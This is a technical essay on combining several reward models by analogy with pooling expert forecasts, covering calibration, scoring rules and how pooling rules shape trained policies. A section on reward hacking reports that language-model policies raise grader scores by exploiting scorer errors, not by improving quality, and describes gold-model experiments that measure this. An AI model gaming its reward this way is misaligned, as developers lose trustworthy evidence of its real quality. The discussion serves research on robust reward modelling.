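# Combining several reward models: what the pooling of expert forecasts teaches

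## Graders, scores and pooled forecasts

Companies train large language models to predict text, then improve them by scoring their responses. People can't score responses fast enough for this second stage, so most of the scores come from a *grader*, which is any automatic scorer. Some graders are *reward models*, which developers train, usually on human comparisons, to give a response a number. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to give a score. All graders make mistakes, and a common remedy is to run several and combine their scores. Two reasonable rules for combining the scores can lead to different choices of response.

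Statisticians and philosophers have worked for much longer on a closely related problem, which is how to combine several experts' probabilities for the same event into the single probability that a decision-maker needs. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who observed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. They credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with starting the modern literature. The two problems are related because a reward model is trained to predict the probability that a person will prefer one response to another.

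### Training a reward model from comparisons

Relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. A typical dataset therefore holds prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. Getting from such records to a score takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

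P(y₁ beats y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Inverting the formula shows that the score difference equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)).

The reward model is normally a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 for a pair in which it trails by 2, so badly ordered pairs influence training more. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and treats the Bradley-Terry model as only a local approximation to a complex feedback process. One reason for caution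 is that a single hidden number per response cannot represent people who tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The training loss depends only on the differences between a grader's scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores changes no predicted preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any constant that depends only on the prompt. Both r and r′ fit the data equally well. Two graders trained on the same data can therefore end up with different constants, which matters when a rule compares one grader's raw score with another's.

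### Selecting and training with the score

The *policy* is the model that the scores are meant to improve, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The simplest way to use a grader is *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of final responses, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of that shift. It is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, and it is zero when the two distributions match. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reached only about 8.4, because the number of samples needed grows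 exponentially with the divergence.

With one grader, best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) builds on this point, arguing that a reward model needs to preserve the correct ranking, which any increasing transformation of the true reward does. The sizes of the gaps between scores matter when several graders' scores are added together, and in the other main method they matter even with a single grader.

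That method is reinforcement learning with a *KL penalty*. Training changes the policy π to maximise

average score − beta × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and beta sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible policy has an exact form:

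π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one.

The proof starts by taking logarithms of the formula, which gives r(y) = beta × log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + beta × log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives beta × log Z − beta × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from that one property of the divergence, and notes that physics, control theory and language-model research each arrived at the same exponential form, though language-model research largely rediscovered it.

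Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and one scores 1 point higher. With beta at 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, so the scale of a grader's scores affects how strongly training favours higher-scoring responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant C(x) leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it cancels in the normalisation.

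*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a Bayesian interpretation in which the starting policy is a prior over responses and exp(r/beta) serves as the evidence. Combining several graders' scores then means deciding how much evidence they provide together, which is close to the question forecasters ask about experts.

### Reward hacking and the gold-reward test

Both methods search for high scores, and graders give some high scores by mistake. *Reward hacking* means raising the score by exploiting a grader's errors, without gaining *true reward*, the quality the grader should measure. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite model cards as evidence that recent frontier models reward hack. But Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports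 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

A score can overstate quality even when the policy has no intent to cheat. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a toy case in which the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A high score then reflects both quality and luck. The expected true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)), so when the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real. Further selection still helps in this case, but the true reward rises by less than the score. Real graders can do worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define overoptimisation as the regime in which pushing the score higher makes the true reward fall.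 This cannot happen in the toy case, so where it does happen, the errors must have some other structure. For instance, they may be concentrated in unusual responses that the policy produces only under strong optimisation.

Measuring any of this requires the true reward, and collecting enough human labels to estimate it would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large *gold* reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a policy against a smaller model and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

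Human annotators are less consistent than a gold model. Coste and colleagues, who used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, therefore also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped, close to the rate at which annotators disagree. Aouad and colleagues scaled the design up to a 70-billion-parameter gold model, graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. To add noise, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which makes mistakes common on close pairs and rare on lopsided ones. This seems more realistic than a uniform flip rate, which makes errors as likely on an obvious pair as on a hard one.

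This set-up shows exactly whether a policy improved, but only as judged by the gold model. The gold model is itself a neural network, and may be easier for a small network to imitate than a person would be. If the gold model and the graders depart from human judgment in the same way, the set-up also counts that error as quality and fails to detect it. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human preference data and evaluated with a larger reward model. Because that evaluator was trained on the same data as the graders, they worried about correlated errors and added judgments from PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not been trained on that data.

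### Pooling rules and what makes a forecast good

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define a pooling function as one that combines several individuals' probability assignments into a single collective assignment. In their example, three climate experts give the same event probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The equal-weight average is 0.5. If the first expert is more competent and gets a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others, the average drops to 0.42. A geometric average is another of the many options. An *ensemble* of graders likewise needs a function that combines m scores into one, and "pooling rule" can refer to both kinds of function.

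To choose among pooling rules, we need a standard for what makes a forecast good. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a forecasting method *calibrated* if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If a grader is calibrated, people should agree with it on 80% of the response pairs to which it gives 0.8.

Calibration alone doesn't make a grader useful. A grader that gives 0.5 to every pair, with the pairs in random order, is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates the problem with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. One forecaster knew the current state of the weather, and another always issued the long-run distribution, which had twice the variance. Both passed the standard check, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the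 percentiles of the forecasts. They differed in *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. For a yes/no question, a sharp forecast is one near 0 or 1. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make forecasts sharper by exaggerating.

A *scoring rule* puts both virtues into one number by charging the forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other statement costs more. (Some works, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, turn the sign round and speak of a reward to maximise.) Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. With p the probability of "yes" and y equal to 1 for yes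 and 0 for no, they are:

- the Brier score, (p − y)²;
- the logarithmic score, −log of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

A forecaster who believes that a response has a 0.7 chance of winning expects a Brier score of 0.21 from stating 0.7 and 0.25 from stating 0.9. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better by being honest. If the score is instead the plain distance |p − y| between the stated probability and the outcome, the forecaster expects 0.42 from stating 0.7 and only 0.30 from stating 1. This second rule is improper because the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

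The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes differently. A forecast of 0.99 for the response that loses receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, which has a maximum of 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so any claim that one pooling rule beats another should specify the score used.

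Minimising the logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. The loss for training a reward model is exactly this score, applied to the probability the model gives to the chosen response winning. A reward model is therefore trained as a forecaster, and training pushes its forecasts towards the true probabilities, at least on comparisons like those in the training data.

### One quality or several

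People who speak of "several graders" may have either of two arrangements in mind, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble.

The graders may all estimate the same quality. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Each model estimates how often people would prefer one response to another, so if two models give 0.9 and 0.3 for the same pair, at least one is wrong. Even when all five agree, they may all be wrong.

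Graders may also measure different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. Clear instructions for something dangerous might deserve 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, without either grader being wrong. Their average, 0.6, expresses a trade-off rather than an estimate of a probability, and the weights reflect how much safety someone would give up for how much help. More data would not bring these two scores together. The best practical test of whether a disagreement is error is probably whether the graders would converge given unlimited data and perfect training.

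Forecast pooling applies to graders that score the same quality. Dietrich and List treat pooling as merging opinions on factual matters, and they separate epistemic reasons for choosing a pooling rule, such as tracking the truth, from procedural reasons, such as representing each individual fairly. Only the epistemic reasons matter when pooling five copies of a reward model, because there is no need to represent the copies fairly. A helpfulness grader and a safety grader don't estimate the same fact, so arguments from the forecasting literature need further work before they can be applied to combining their scores.

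Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, and some is surely a difference in taste. Two reward models trained on judgments from different groups of annotators may therefore disagree partly because one model is wrong and partly because the groups want different things, even if both models are labelled "helpfulness".

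### A running example

Suppose three graders each give the probability that a response beats a fixed reference response to the same prompt.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.667 |
| Response B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.667 |

Stating the scores as probabilities of beating a common reference removes each grader's arbitrary constant, because these probabilities depend only on score differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Grader 1 scores A 2.20 points above the reference, while Grader 3 scores it 0.85 points below. All three graders score B between 0.62 and 0.85 points above the reference.

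If the graders all estimate the same quality, Grader 3's score of 0.30 for A may reflect a real fault that the other two missed, or it may be an error. If they measure three different qualities, A is very good on two and poor on the third, while B is fairly good on all three. Both responses have an arithmetic mean of 0.667 in each case, so the mean gives no reason to prefer either. Other rules break the tie, some in favor of A and some in favor of B.

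## Averaging probabilities or votes

The arithmetic mean, which gave responses A and B the same value, 0.667, is the equal-weight case of the *linear pool*. The general form is w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ, where the weights are fixed and nonnegative and sum to one. Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace.

Voting is the same as averaging after rounding each grader's probability to 1 or 0. The average is then the share of graders in favour. Against the reference response, A wins two votes out of three and B wins all three. But if the graders vote between A and B directly, A wins, because Graders 1 and 2 both rate it higher. So a vote can break the tie either way, depending on which question the graders answer. Rounding also makes 0.51 count for as much as 0.99.

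### When the average is exactly right

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which relation between the sources makes each pooling rule correct. Their example for the average is an ambiguous question about "Cambridge", which may mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, and a claim has probability 0.3 under one and 0.8 under the other, then by the law of total probability the claim has probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. If the readings are not equally likely, the correct weights are their probabilities.

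The same reasoning applies to graders if exactly one of them is right and nobody knows which. If one of the three figures for response A (0.90, 0.80 and 0.30) is the true probability, and each grader is equally likely to have supplied it, the correct estimate is their average, 0.667. Tammet and colleagues give the averaging of neural-network ensembles as another case, where the unknown is which member is right. Assuming that one member is right seems generous for reward models trained on the same data, since all of them may be wrong.

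Under the Brier score, the average of several reports also scores at least as well as those reports do on average, even if no grader is right. Take the reports 0.3 and 0.8 again. If the answer turns out to be yes, they score 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.265, while the pooled 0.55 scores 0.2025. If the answer is no, the reports average 0.365 and the pool scores 0.3025. The pool is better by 0.0625 in both cases, which is the variance of the two reports. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the linear pool beats the average score of its members by exactly the amount of their disagreement. The proof covers a family of proper scoring rules that includes the Brier score but not the logarithmic score. In the running example, the gain is 0.069 for response A and less than 0.001 for B. However, one good grader among several poor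 ones can still beat the pool.

### The axioms, and the cap on each grader's influence

Another defence of the linear pool starts from two properties that a pooling rule ought to have. *Eventwise independence* means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the individuals give it. *Unanimity preservation* means that if all the individuals hold the same opinion, the pooled opinion matches it. Dietrich and List present the theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that only linear pools have both properties when there are more than two possible outcomes.

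In outline, the argument starts with a comparison that has three possible outcomes: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Let x be the list of the graders' probabilities for the first outcome and y their list for the second. By independence, some function D turns each list into a pooled probability, and we can use unanimity to show that D is the same for every event. Probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up, so D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only nonnegative functions that satisfy this equation are weighted sums, and unanimity makes the weights sum to one.

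Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for independence. It lets a group split a large problem into separate questions, and it prevents manipulation of the agenda. For graders, the second argument means that a developer who splits "the second response is better" into "slightly better" and "much better" cannot change the pooled probability that the first response is better by doing so.

Still, I doubt the theorem should carry much weight here.

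Comparing one response with a fixed reference is a yes/no question, and for such questions, other rules also satisfy both axioms, including the average of log-odds. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one, because averaging may fail to use all the information behind the individual opinions. For copies of a reward model, only an epistemic justification matters. The example of the two readings does give averaging such a justification, but only where the sources describe alternative cases, whereas Dietrich and List consider people who hold evidence about the same case.

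More important in practice, no grader can move the linear pool by more than its weight. With three equally weighted graders, a response that fools one into reporting 1 instead of 0 raises the pooled probability by one third. The cap also limits graders that are right. If two graders give a response 0.95 and the third correctly gives it 0, the pooled probability is still 0.63. Rules that combine log-odds or raw scores have no such cap.

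### Equal weights or estimated ones

Forecasters have tried for decades to give more accurate forecasts more weight, as would seem natural with graders, and the results have been disappointing. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) quotes their description of it as "the repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best weighting schemes in Stock and Watson's comparison were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data.

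The usual explanation is error in estimating the weights. Suppose two forecasters make uncorrelated errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse. A weight that misses the optimum by d adds 2.5d² to the variance, so an estimate that is off by more than 0.1 does worse than equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* reports from earlier work that the possible gain is often small and that estimated weights often lie further from the optimum than equal weights do.

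*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes this account. It finds that, to a first approximation, estimating the weights adds no sampling variability to the usual tests of accuracy. The variability comes from the underlying forecasting models and can easily hide large differences between weighting schemes. If this is right, some of the evidence for equal weights comes from tests that could not have detected an improvement.

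Estimated weights sometimes beat equal weights. Wang and colleagues describe the M4 forecasting competition, which used 100,000 time series. A simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, but the method that came second overall learned how to weight nine models from 42 features of each series, and all of the top three methods learned from the whole collection. The large amount of relevant data seems to explain their success. Krüger notes that some European economic data are quarterly and start only in 2002, which gives about a hundred observations. A developer may have thousands of labelled comparisons, so the puzzle is weaker evidence against estimated weights for graders than for economic forecasts. But each label is a noisy yes or no, and the weights may stop being suitable as training changes the responses that the graders judge.

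For some ensembles, estimating weights helps little, however much data there is. Krüger proves that equal weights are optimal when all the members have the same expected score and every pair disagrees by the same expected amount. Reward models that differ only in their random seed, like the five that Coste and colleagues trained, should come close to meeting both conditions, but graders built from different base models or data may not.

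### The cost of using the wrong rule

For the reports 0.3 and 0.8, the linear pool gives 0.55. The geometric pool, which averages log-odds, gives 0.57, and the multiplicative pool, which multiplies odds, gives 0.63. Tammet and colleagues simulated using each rule in a setting that suits a different rule. They measured the loss with the logarithmic score in bits, relative to a forecaster who knows the correct probability given the reports. The last column of the table shows how much that ideal forecaster gains over someone who always says 0.5.

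| How the two reports arise | Loss, linear | Loss, geometric | Loss, multiplicative | Ideal gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative readings, one of which applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Independent evidence about the same case | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Independent evidence, with every log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

A loss of 0.089 bits per round compounds. When the evidence is independent, a gambler who bets at even odds using the average ends 100 rounds with about 1/478 of the wealth of one who uses the multiplicative pool.

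The average keeps 79% of the available gain in that setting. Multiplying the odds of alternative readings is a worse mistake, because it loses more than the whole available gain, and the forecaster would do better saying 0.5 every time. For someone who knows little about how the graders relate, these results support averaging, but they support the geometric pool slightly more because its largest loss in the table is 0.070, against 0.089 for the average. The simulations use two sources with known mechanisms, so they show how much each assumption affects the results, but not which assumption real graders satisfy.

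These differences would not show up in accuracy alone. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two reports, all three rules give a probability above 0.5 exactly when p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1. With three graders, this no longer holds. For example, reports of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.10 have an arithmetic mean of 0.48, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.53.

### Why an average of calibrated graders is underconfident

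The main objection to the linear pool is that its forecasts are miscalibrated even when the individual forecasters are well calibrated. Suppose two graders each see a different clue about whether a response will beat the reference. The response wins half the time overall, and each clue points the right way 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each grader reports a 0.8 probability of a win after a favorable clue and 0.2 after an unfavorable one, so both are perfectly calibrated.

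| Clues | Share of cases | Average report | How often the response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 34% | 0.80 | 94% |
| One good, one bad | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both bad | 34% | 0.20 | 6% |

When both clues are good, the average stays at 0.80 even though the response wins 94% of the time. Two independent clues are stronger evidence than one, but an average can never exceed the highest report.

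The problem is general. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. For yes/no questions a proof takes only a few steps:

1. Let Y be 1 if the response wins and 0 otherwise. If a report p is calibrated, the long-run average of Y × p equals the long-run average of p².
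2. Let q be the pooled probability. Since q is a weighted sum of the reports, the average of Y × q equals the weighted sum of the averages of the pᵢ².
3. That sum exceeds the average of q² by the average of D, where D = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − q)² is the graders' disagreement on a case.
4. If q were calibrated, step 1 would apply to it and the excess would be zero. So q can be calibrated only if the graders always agree.

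The excess is positive, so the true frequencies vary more than the pooled probabilities do. Krüger measures the underconfidence by comparing the pool's actual Brier score with the score it would get on average if its probabilities were correct. The gap is twice the average disagreement, because disagreement raises the uncertainty implied by the pool's probabilities and also lowers its actual error. In the example, the average disagreement is 0.0288. The pool's probabilities imply a Brier score of 0.1888, and its actual score is 0.1312, a gap of 0.0576.

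Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the *beta-transformed linear pool*. It passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters the user fits to past outcomes. With both parameters at 1, the average doesn't change. With both at 3, the transformation is 10q³ − 15q⁴ + 6q⁵, which keeps 0.50 at 0.50 and raises 0.80 to 0.942. The 0.942 nearly matches the true frequency in the example.

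The objection assumes calibrated members, but real forecasters are often overconfident. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, examined how linear rules affect the calibration of expert judgments. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that averaging tends to spread forecasts out, and suggest that this helps explain its success in practice, where individual forecasts are frequently too narrow. The two graders with separate clues show how averaging can produce a calibrated pool from overconfident members. Suppose that each grader doubles its log-odds, so that it reports 0.94 after a good clue when it should report 0.80. Their average is then 0.94 when both clues are good, 0.50 when they conflict and 0.06 when both are bad, which is the correct probability in all three cases.

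This depends on the graders using separate clues. If both overconfident graders use the same clue, they always agree, and their average is 0.94 for responses that win 80% of the time. Averaging can correct overconfidence only to the extent that the graders disagree.

### What underconfidence does to a ranking

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If a pool reports 0.80 whenever the true probability is 0.94, and 0.20 whenever it is 0.06, it still ranks the responses correctly and best-of-n picks the same one. The beta transformation can't improve best-of-n, because an increasing function of the average never changes which response comes first.

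Underconfidence matters when the size of the score affects training or decisions. Suppose a developer uses the log-odds of the pooled probability as the reward in training with a KL penalty. A pooled 0.80 gives a reward of 1.39, while the true 0.94 would give 2.77. With half the proper reward, the policy moves less than the evidence justifies, though the developer can correct this by lowering beta. Underconfidence also affects decisions that use a fixed threshold. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that sends an answer to a human reviewer when the probability of a fault is high enough. When the evidence was independent and a review cost a fifth of the loss it prevented, decisions based on the average had an avoidable cost of 0.182 per answer, against a minimum of 0.165.

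Averaging can also rank responses in the wrong order, which is the more serious problem for best-of-n. Suppose two calibrated graders have independent evidence. Both give the first response 0.80, and they give the second 0.99 and 0.55. The averages are 0.80 and 0.77, so the first response wins. But if the prior is one half, multiplying the odds gives the correct probabilities, which are 0.94 for the first response and 0.99 for the second. If instead only one grader is right and nobody knows which, the averages are the correct probabilities and the first response is better. Recalibrating the average does not help determine which case applies, since it leaves the first response ahead in both.

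## Averaging log-odds or raw scores

A reward model outputs a score rather than a probability, so the simplest way to combine several reward models is to average their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives the *logarithmic pool* rather than the linear pool. The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the reward models give to each outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one.

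### Why the mean score is a logarithmic pool

For a yes/no question, the rescaling constant cancels when the pooled probability of "yes" is divided by that of "no". The pooled odds are therefore the weighted geometric mean of the individual odds, and taking logarithms gives

log-odds(pool) = w₁ × log-odds(p₁) + … + wₘ × log-odds(pₘ).

In the Bradley-Terry model, grader i's log-odds for preferring response y to a reference y₀ are rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y₀). The weighted average of these differences is the difference between the two responses' weighted mean scores. Applying the sigmoid to that difference gives exactly the logarithmic pool of the graders' probabilities.

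| | Log-odds from Graders 1, 2 and 3 | Mean log-odds | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.20, 1.39, −0.85 | 0.91 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| Response B | 0.85, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Averaging log-odds breaks the tie between the two responses in favour of A. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so moving from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the log-odds by 0.81, while moving from 0.50 to 0.60 raises them by only 0.41. Grader 1's high probability for A therefore counts for more than it did in the linear pool.

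The arbitrary constants that reward models add for each prompt don't matter here, because they average to a single constant. But the identity requires scores that behave like log-odds. If a developer prompts a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, a one-point difference need not equal one unit of log-odds, so the mean score can't be interpreted in log-odds.

The identity also holds for more than two outcomes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that adding several networks' logits (the numbers that a final softmax layer turns into probabilities) is always logarithmic pooling. Averaging the reward models' scores for each of n candidate responses and then applying a softmax is one example.

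### The policy that the mean score produces

Training with a KL penalty turns this fact about probabilities into one about policies. The optimal policy for grader i alone is πᵢ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(rᵢ(y)/beta) / Zᵢ. Raise each of these policies to the power of its grader's weight and multiply them together. Since the weights sum to one, the factors of π₀ combine to give exactly π₀:

π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₘ(y)^wₘ = π₀(y) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₘrₘ(y)) / beta) / constant.

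The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the mean score, up to rescaling. Training on the mean score therefore targets the logarithmic pool of the policies that training on each grader's score separately would produce. *PoEM* (2026) derives the corresponding product for any linear combination of rewards. It notes that the product is exact only if every policy is optimal, which limited models and imperfect training may prevent.

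*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the weighted sum of a policy's KL divergences to several others equals its divergence to their logarithmic pool, plus a constant. The logarithmic pool of the graders' optimal policies is therefore the policy with the smallest weighted average divergence from them.

A linear pool of policies, by contrast, amounts to picking a grader at random and sampling from that grader's policy, which Lee and colleagues liken to a random dictatorship. Suppose A and B are the only responses, both are equally likely at the start, and beta is 0.1. The policies for Graders 1 and 2 would each produce A more than 99.9% of the time, and Grader 3's policy would almost never produce it, so the linear pool produces A 67% of the time. The logarithmic pool produces A 90% of the time, because A's mean score is 0.217 higher than B's, and dividing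 by beta gives A a log-odds lead of 2.17.

The derivation treats a whole response as one choice, but a language model writes one token at a time. Someone who combines separately trained policies token by token must rescale the probabilities at every step, by a constant that depends on the text so far. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the correction term that the derivation lacks for step-by-step policies. This term lowers the value of any step that leads to situations where the policies disagree. A developer who trains a single policy on the mean score doesn't need it.

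### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known argument for the logarithmic pool is that it satisfies *external Bayesianity*, a property Madansky proposed in 1964. If everyone receives the same new evidence, updating the individual probabilities and then pooling them should give the same result as pooling first and then updating.

Suppose two graders give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 that a response is the better of two, and a fact-check then returns a result that is four times as likely if that response is better than if it is worse. Updating on the result adds ln 4 to each grader's log-odds, and so to their average, because the weights sum to one. The logarithmic pool therefore gives 0.84 whether the graders update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.79 if they update first and 0.83 if they pool first.

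The same property is useful in training. A developer who wants to penalise length gets the same optimal policy whether they subtract the penalty from every grader's score or from the mean.

Dietrich and List think external Bayesianity is compelling only when the individuals hold the same information but interpret it differently. Reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds fit this description well. But the property also assumes that new evidence does not change the weights, which is questionable. In the example, suppose the fact-check result occurs 80% of the time for better responses and 20% for worse ones. The second grader then gives the result a probability of 0.68, and the first gives it 0.38. If the linear pool's weights shift in proportion to these probabilities, it also gives the same answer, 0.83, whether pooling comes before or after updating. So external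 Bayesianity favours the logarithmic pool only if the weights should stay fixed, and they should not if the graders are rival hypotheses, one of which is right.

In return, the logarithmic pool loses eventwise independence. Suppose one grader gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to "first response better", "second slightly better" and "second much better", and another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. If the developer merges the last two categories before pooling, both graders still give 0.5 to the first response, but its pooled probability falls from 0.56 to 0.5. This example contradicts *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026), which describes the logarithmic pool as consistent under such merging. The problem doesn't arise for graders that only compare two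 responses without ties.

### The veto

If any grader gives an outcome a probability of zero, the geometric mean is zero however confident the others are. This is the *veto property*. In practice scores are finite, so the veto is gradual:

| Reports | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.000001 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

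A veto is valuable when one grader has noticed a real fault that the others missed. In the first row, however, the dissenting grader, at 0.05, is exactly as confident as each of the other two, and the logarithmic pool gives a result further from its report than the linear pool does. Only a much more extreme report acts as a veto. Luo and colleagues likewise describe the logarithmic pool as emphasising consensus and as sensitive to probabilities near zero.

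One grader can force the choice of a response as well as veto it, because a probability near 1 that the response will win is a probability near 0 that it will lose.

### Matching the pool to the scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give a justification that assumes nothing about where the forecasts come from. In their setup, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject is paid according to a proper scoring rule, stated so that higher scores are better. The forecaster hires experts and pays each one by the same rule, scaled by the expert's weight. The forecaster's profit is what remains after paying the experts. Their theorem identifies the forecast with the largest guaranteed profit.

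To prove this for a yes/no question, let g(p) be the score for reporting p if the answer is yes, minus the score for reporting p if the answer is no.

1. The profit after a yes minus the profit after a no is g(p) − (w₁g(p₁) + … + wₘg(pₘ)). Choose the report p* that makes this zero, so that the profit is the same either way.
2. Suppose some other report q guaranteed at least as much profit. Then q would score at least as well as p* whatever happened.
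3. Someone who believed p* would therefore lose nothing by stating q, which a strictly proper score rules out. So p* is the unique best report.

For the Brier score (with its sign reversed), g(p) is 2p − 1, so p* is the average of the probabilities, known as the linear pool. For the logarithmic score, g(p) is the log-odds, so p* is the logarithmic pool.

If two experts report probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 that the answer is yes, the logarithmic pool is 0.567. Its logarithmic score beats the experts' average score by 0.146 whether the answer is yes or no. The linear pool is 0.55, and its score beats the same average by 0.116 if the answer is yes and by 0.185 if it is no.

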